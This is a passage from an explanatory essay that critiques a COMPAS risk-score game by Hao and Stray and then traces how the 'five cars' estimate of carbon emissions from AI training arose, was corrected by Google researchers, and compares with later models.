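Hao and Stray acknowledge in a footnote that they "oversimplify" by treating arrests as equivalent to crimes, but readers who skip the footnotes will miss this serious objection. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some empty dots may represent people who offended and were never caught, and some filled dots may represent people who did nothing. If police catch offenders at different rates in the two groups, even the measured error rates can be misleading. Hao and Stray also warn in the footnote that many rearrests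 are for technical violations such as missing a court date, but this doesn't apply to the game's data because ProPublica had excluded arrests for missed hearings.

The game also gives the wrong period for COMPAS's predictions, describing them as predictions of arrest while a defendant awaits trial. Northpointe's guide describes a two-year forecast, and ProPublica measured arrests over two years, so the 52% and 39% are much too high as estimates of arrests before trial. They are probably too high even for two years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), which appeared four months before the game, found that ProPublica had kept people with new arrests whom it should have dropped. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap remains.

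Hao and Stray had a stronger case against secrecy, though they overstated how much was hidden. They wrote that the public cannot review COMPAS because its formula is a trade secret. The formula was secret, but ProPublica had checked its results with public records, and the game let any reader do the same. They favoured a remedy that would make such checks routine. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, praised a 2019 bill that would have required companies to assess their systems for bias without prescribing one definition of fairness, but Congress did not pass it.

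The game's largest omission is the judge's discretion, since a score above the line sends a person to jail automatically, whereas real judges can ignore it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes research in Virginia, where judges changed their sentencing after they began using a risk tool and later came to rely on it less. They also took the defendant's age, gender and race into account, so making a score less biased "will not necessarily reduce bias in use". Measuring how a score changes decisions requires a comparison with judges who don't have it. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a randomised trial in Utah that made this comparison, in which judges made the first decision about release from paper files, some with a risk score and some without.

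The game's title suggests a comparison with a judge, but the game gives no error rates for judges. Judges' decisions may also be a poor benchmark. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted a separate machine-learning model to each judge's decisions and found that small, readable formulas could capture them. In some cases the judges differed substantially, so similar defendants were treated unequally depending on who heard the case.

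## The 2019 report on the carbon cost of training language models

In June 2019, Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that training one AI model can emit as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes, a headline people still repeat. Her source was *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Researchers at Google later showed that the computation behind that figure had emitted about one eighty-eighth as much as the study estimated. By 2020, though, training a single large language model could emit more carbon than five cars do in their lifetimes.

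### A tip over lunch

Hao, who had minored in energy studies, suspected early in her time on the AI beat that training models used a great deal of electricity. AI researchers can easily overlook this because they rent distant servers, while bitcoin miners sit in the same room as their computers. She told Hickey that some training was "probably nearing" the energy intensity of bitcoin mining.

Her guess was much too high for 2019. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) cited estimates that Bitcoin used 78 to 121 terawatt-hours in 2021, while all of Google used 12.2 in 2019. The gap has since narrowed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the power demand of AI systems through 2024 at roughly half of Bitcoin's.

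Hao was waiting for a paper that estimated the carbon cost of training language models. When she mentioned this over lunch to a friend who researched AI at MIT, the friend had seen a tweet about such a paper two days earlier. Emma Strubell, the lead author and then a PhD candidate, had not yet made a draft public, so Hao "hounded" Strubell for a copy. She also asked two outside researchers for comment, and both said the scale had surprised them. She quoted nobody at Google, which had run the computation with the largest estimated emissions. Someone there might have caught the mistake in that estimate, although Google's researchers did not publish a correction until 2021.

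### Where the 626,155 pounds came from

Strubell and colleagues expressed emissions in *carbon dioxide equivalent*, or CO2e, a single measure for the warming effect of all greenhouse gases. They trained well-known language models on their own machines for up to a day each and recorded how much power the processors and memory drew. They took the full training times from the papers that had introduced the models. Then they added 58% for cooling and other overheads, the average for data centres in 2018, and multiplied by 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the American average:

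CO2e in pounds = 0.954 × 1.58 × hours × watts / 1,000

The largest estimate was for *neural architecture search*, or NAS, in which a program trains many candidate network designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used NAS to improve the transformer, and reported that their search took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues worked out what that many steps would cost on a machine with eight of Nvidia's P100 graphics processors:

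- The larger version of the original Transformer model had needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps, so 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours, or 31 years on one machine.
- At 1,515 watts, plus the 58% overhead, the machine would use 656,347 kilowatt-hours.
- At 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour, the emissions would be 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

They put the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds. Most of their other estimates were tiny by comparison:

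| Work | CO2e (pounds) | Car lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, smaller version | 26 | 0.0002 |
| Transformer, larger version | 192 | 0.002 |
| ELMo | 262 | 0.002 |
| BERT, smaller version | 1,438 | 0.01 |
| The authors' own six-month project | 78,468 | 0.6 |
| Neural architecture search | 626,155 | 5.0 |

The six-month project produced a model that analyses the grammar of sentences. It took 4,789 training jobs, some of which crashed within minutes, and kept about 60 graphics processors busy for 172 days. A single run of the finished model accounted for only 39 pounds of carbon emissions. Because the authors had complete logs, this is probably their most dependable evidence on the resources research uses, and it would have made a better headline. Hao wrote that the project was "likely representative of typical work in the field", but one project is weak evidence for that, and this one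 may not be typical because it won a best-paper award.

The study also contained a clue that the search estimate was too high. Strubell and colleagues estimated the cost of running the search on TPUs, Google's own machine-learning chips, using the speed Google had reported. Renting TPUs would have cost between $44,055 and $146,848, compared with between $942,973 and $3.2 million for graphics processors. For BERT, a Google language model, switching to TPUs cut the cost by only a little under half. A saving of more than 95% on the search should have raised the question of whether the two calculations described the same work. But Strubell and colleagues could not compare emissions, because Google had not published how much power TPUs drew.

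In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research* (2020), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum halved the search estimate to 313,078 pounds, or the lifetime emissions of two and a half cars. Their original calculation had assumed that cloud computing used roughly the average American energy mix, as Amazon's data centres did, but Amazon now reported that half its energy was renewable. The revision left a larger error uncorrected because they didn't yet know about it.

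### The headline and the article

Hao's article is more careful than its headline. She wrote that emissions "exploded" when researchers added tuning steps, and she singled out NAS as extraordinarily costly for little benefit. Without NAS, she wrote, the model with the highest emissions was BERT, at roughly 1,400 pounds, which is about a ninetieth of a car's lifetime emissions. But she opened with the 626,000-pound figure and attributed it simply to training "several common large AI models". On the magazine's website, a subscription notice follows the third paragraph, before any mention of NAS, so readers without a subscription may see the comparison with cars but not the qualifications.

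The study is partly to blame, because its summary table lists the search under the heading "Training one model", as a variant of the Transformer.

Hao also described the study as a "life cycle assessment", which follows a product from raw materials to disposal, but Strubell and colleagues counted only the electricity used to run the computers. According to Hao, the car's emissions included its manufacture, so the comparison included emissions from manufacturing the car but not the computers.

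Her statement that costs "grew proportionally to model size" is wrong too. The version of BERT in the study has 110 million parameters, about half as many as the larger Transformer's 213 million, yet training it emitted more than seven times as much carbon. Emissions also depend on the number of chips and the length of training. BERT had the highest emissions only among the models for which the study estimated them. GPT-2 had no estimate because OpenAI had trained it on TPUs, but renting the chips for it would have cost over three times as much as for BERT.

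Hao herself told Hickey that she should have distinguished more clearly in the piece between developing models in research and the everyday models that companies use, for example to order a Facebook feed. She thought the companies' everyday models were probably much smaller, since companies have to pay for the computing. She said researchers have "perverse incentives" to use as much computing power as they can to beat a benchmark and publish a paper.

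The distinction is useful, but a company ran the search, and companies now train nearly all of the largest models. Training also accounts for only part of the carbon emissions. Patterson and colleagues cited an Nvidia estimate that 80–90% of machine-learning work is running finished models, which takes little energy each time but happens constantly.

The last part of Hao's article, on who can afford this kind of research, has held up best. Strubell told her that training huge models was "not feasible for academics". The study recommended a government-funded computing centre that universities could share, and calculated that buying the hardware for the six-month project would have cost $145,000, about half the price of renting it on demand. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 87 notable AI models in 2025 and universities produced one.

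### Google's correction

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, left the company in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. The paper cited the 284-tonne estimate. Hao obtained the draft and reported on it, and she included a complaint by Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, that it overlooked research on making models more efficient.

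Dean also co-wrote the correction that Patterson and colleagues published the following April. Most of the group worked at Google, and it included the researchers who had run the search, so they had an interest in a lower number but also had the records. They accepted some responsibility for the confusion, since the details that Strubell and colleagues needed were scattered across the original paper. They also thanked Strubell for suggestions.

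Google's search had tested its candidate designs on a less demanding substitute for the full task. It used the smaller version of the Transformer, which reduced the computation per step by a factor of 2.3. It also processed 4,096 units of text per step instead of 32,768, so it needed one chip where Strubell and colleagues had assumed eight. These differences made their estimate 18.7 times too high. On the same graphics processors, in an average data centre, the search would have emitted 33,544 pounds, about a quarter of a car's lifetime emissions.

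Google's equipment reduced this further. Its TPUs did 3.3 times as much of the search per watt, and its data centre in Georgia had an overhead of 10% instead of 58%. Cleaner power did not contribute to the reduction, because the local electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the American average. Patterson and colleagues put the actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, roughly the same as three passengers' return flights between San Francisco and New York.

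Anyone can check the factor of 18.7 against the published description of the search. The remaining factor of nearly five depends on Google's own measurements, but correcting for the first alone reduces the estimate from five cars' lifetime emissions to a fraction of one car's.

Patterson and colleagues also complained that the popular press had treated the search's emissions as those of training a single model. They compared this to using a supercomputer to design an efficient light bulb, then adding the simulation's entire emissions to every bulb's footprint. The search produced the Evolved Transformer, which matched the original Transformer's accuracy with about 25% less energy. Google used it for a chatbot called Meena and saved an estimated 48.5 tonnes of emissions, some 15 times what the search had emitted. Hao had described NAS as costly "for little performance benefit". She was right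 that the gain in translation quality was very small, but she left out the energy saved by people who reused the design.

In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) wrote that training an Evolved Transformer emits 2.4 kilograms, 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes some papers had given for it. That ratio is favorable to Google, because the 2.4 kilograms are what remains after deducting the company's purchases of clean energy. Without the deduction, Google's own earlier table gives 14.3 kilograms, so anyone who mistook the search for an ordinary training run still overestimated the emissions by a factor of about 20,000.

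But the 2021 correction also contained an estimate for GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model OpenAI announced in 2020. Training it used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the disputed figure for the search. That single training run emitted as much as almost ten cars. Hao's headline was wrong about the computation it described, but within about a year it was true of the largest models.

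Patterson and colleagues nevertheless predicted in 2022 that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before the end of the decade if everybody used efficient models, chips and data centres, and clean electricity. One reason for optimism was that Google's GLaM scored better than GPT-3, and training it had emitted about 14 times less carbon. But the prediction assumed that developers wouldn't use the efficiency gains to train much larger models, and they did. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that carbon-saving strategies had failed to curb the growth. Replacing chips early to save electricity also shifts some of the environmental damage to manufacturing, which neither Strubell's nor Google's estimates counted.

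### Training emissions after GPT-3

Strubell returned to the number in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), written with Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and a fourth author. They traced its spread to a tweet in which an author of the 2019 study had shared the table with the five-car comparison. Specialists could be expected to know that a search was exceptional, but journalists picked up the number and people began to treat it as typical. Of the 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use that they examined, nine also repeated the five-car claim.

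However, they pointed out that the emissions developers have recently reported typically exceed the original estimate. Google reported 1,247.61 tonnes for training its Gemma models, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models, 40 times the original estimate. These totals each cover several models, but the largest Llama 3 model alone accounted for 8,930 tonnes.

Emissions figures for the newest models are mostly outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated emissions for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, by much the same method as Strubell and colleagues. It started from 246 million chip-hours, accounted for the chips' average power draw, other equipment and cooling, and estimated that training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It then assumed that all the electricity came from natural gas. Epoch AI warned that the chip-hours figure is based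 largely on vague public statements by xAI, and Stanford HAI's estimate for the same model is less than half as high.

| Model | CO2e (tonnes) | Car lifetimes | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 30 | 0.5 | Luccioni and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 552 | 10 | Patterson and colleagues |
| DeepSeek v3 | 597 | 10 | Stanford HAI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,930 | 156 | Luccioni and colleagues |
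| Grok 4, lower estimate | 72,816 | about 1,300 | Stanford HAI |
| Grok 4, higher estimate | 154,000 | about 2,700 | Epoch AI |

BLOOM and GPT-3 are almost the same size. Training GPT-3 took about two and a half times as much energy but emitted 18 times as much carbon, mainly because BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where most electricity is nuclear. Even for models of the same size, then, no single number can represent the emissions from training.

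Stanford HAI still compares AI models' emissions with those of a car, as the 2019 study did. It describes Grok 4's emissions as "more than the lifetime carbon emissions of an average car", though they are more than a thousand times as high.

Training most models emits far less than this. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) estimated the emissions from training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The total was about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000, or an average of a fifth of a car's lifetime emissions per model. Training Grok 4 alone may have emitted more than training all of them together. Wang and colleagues inferred much of this from incomplete information, since fewer than 0.2% of the models on the site disclose any environmental footprint.

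Developers of leading models have also become less likely to disclose their energy use and emissions. Luccioni and colleagues found that the share of notable models whose developers directly reported either figure peaked at 10% in 2022. In August 2026 the Russian newspaper Vedomosti relayed a Bloomberg report that the largest American AI companies disclose almost no emissions data. The following month, Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use and emissions of closed models from outside. California is requiring large companies, including AI firms, to report their emissions, but Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* warned in November 2026 that a recent federal appeals court ruling could make AI's full footprint harder to track.
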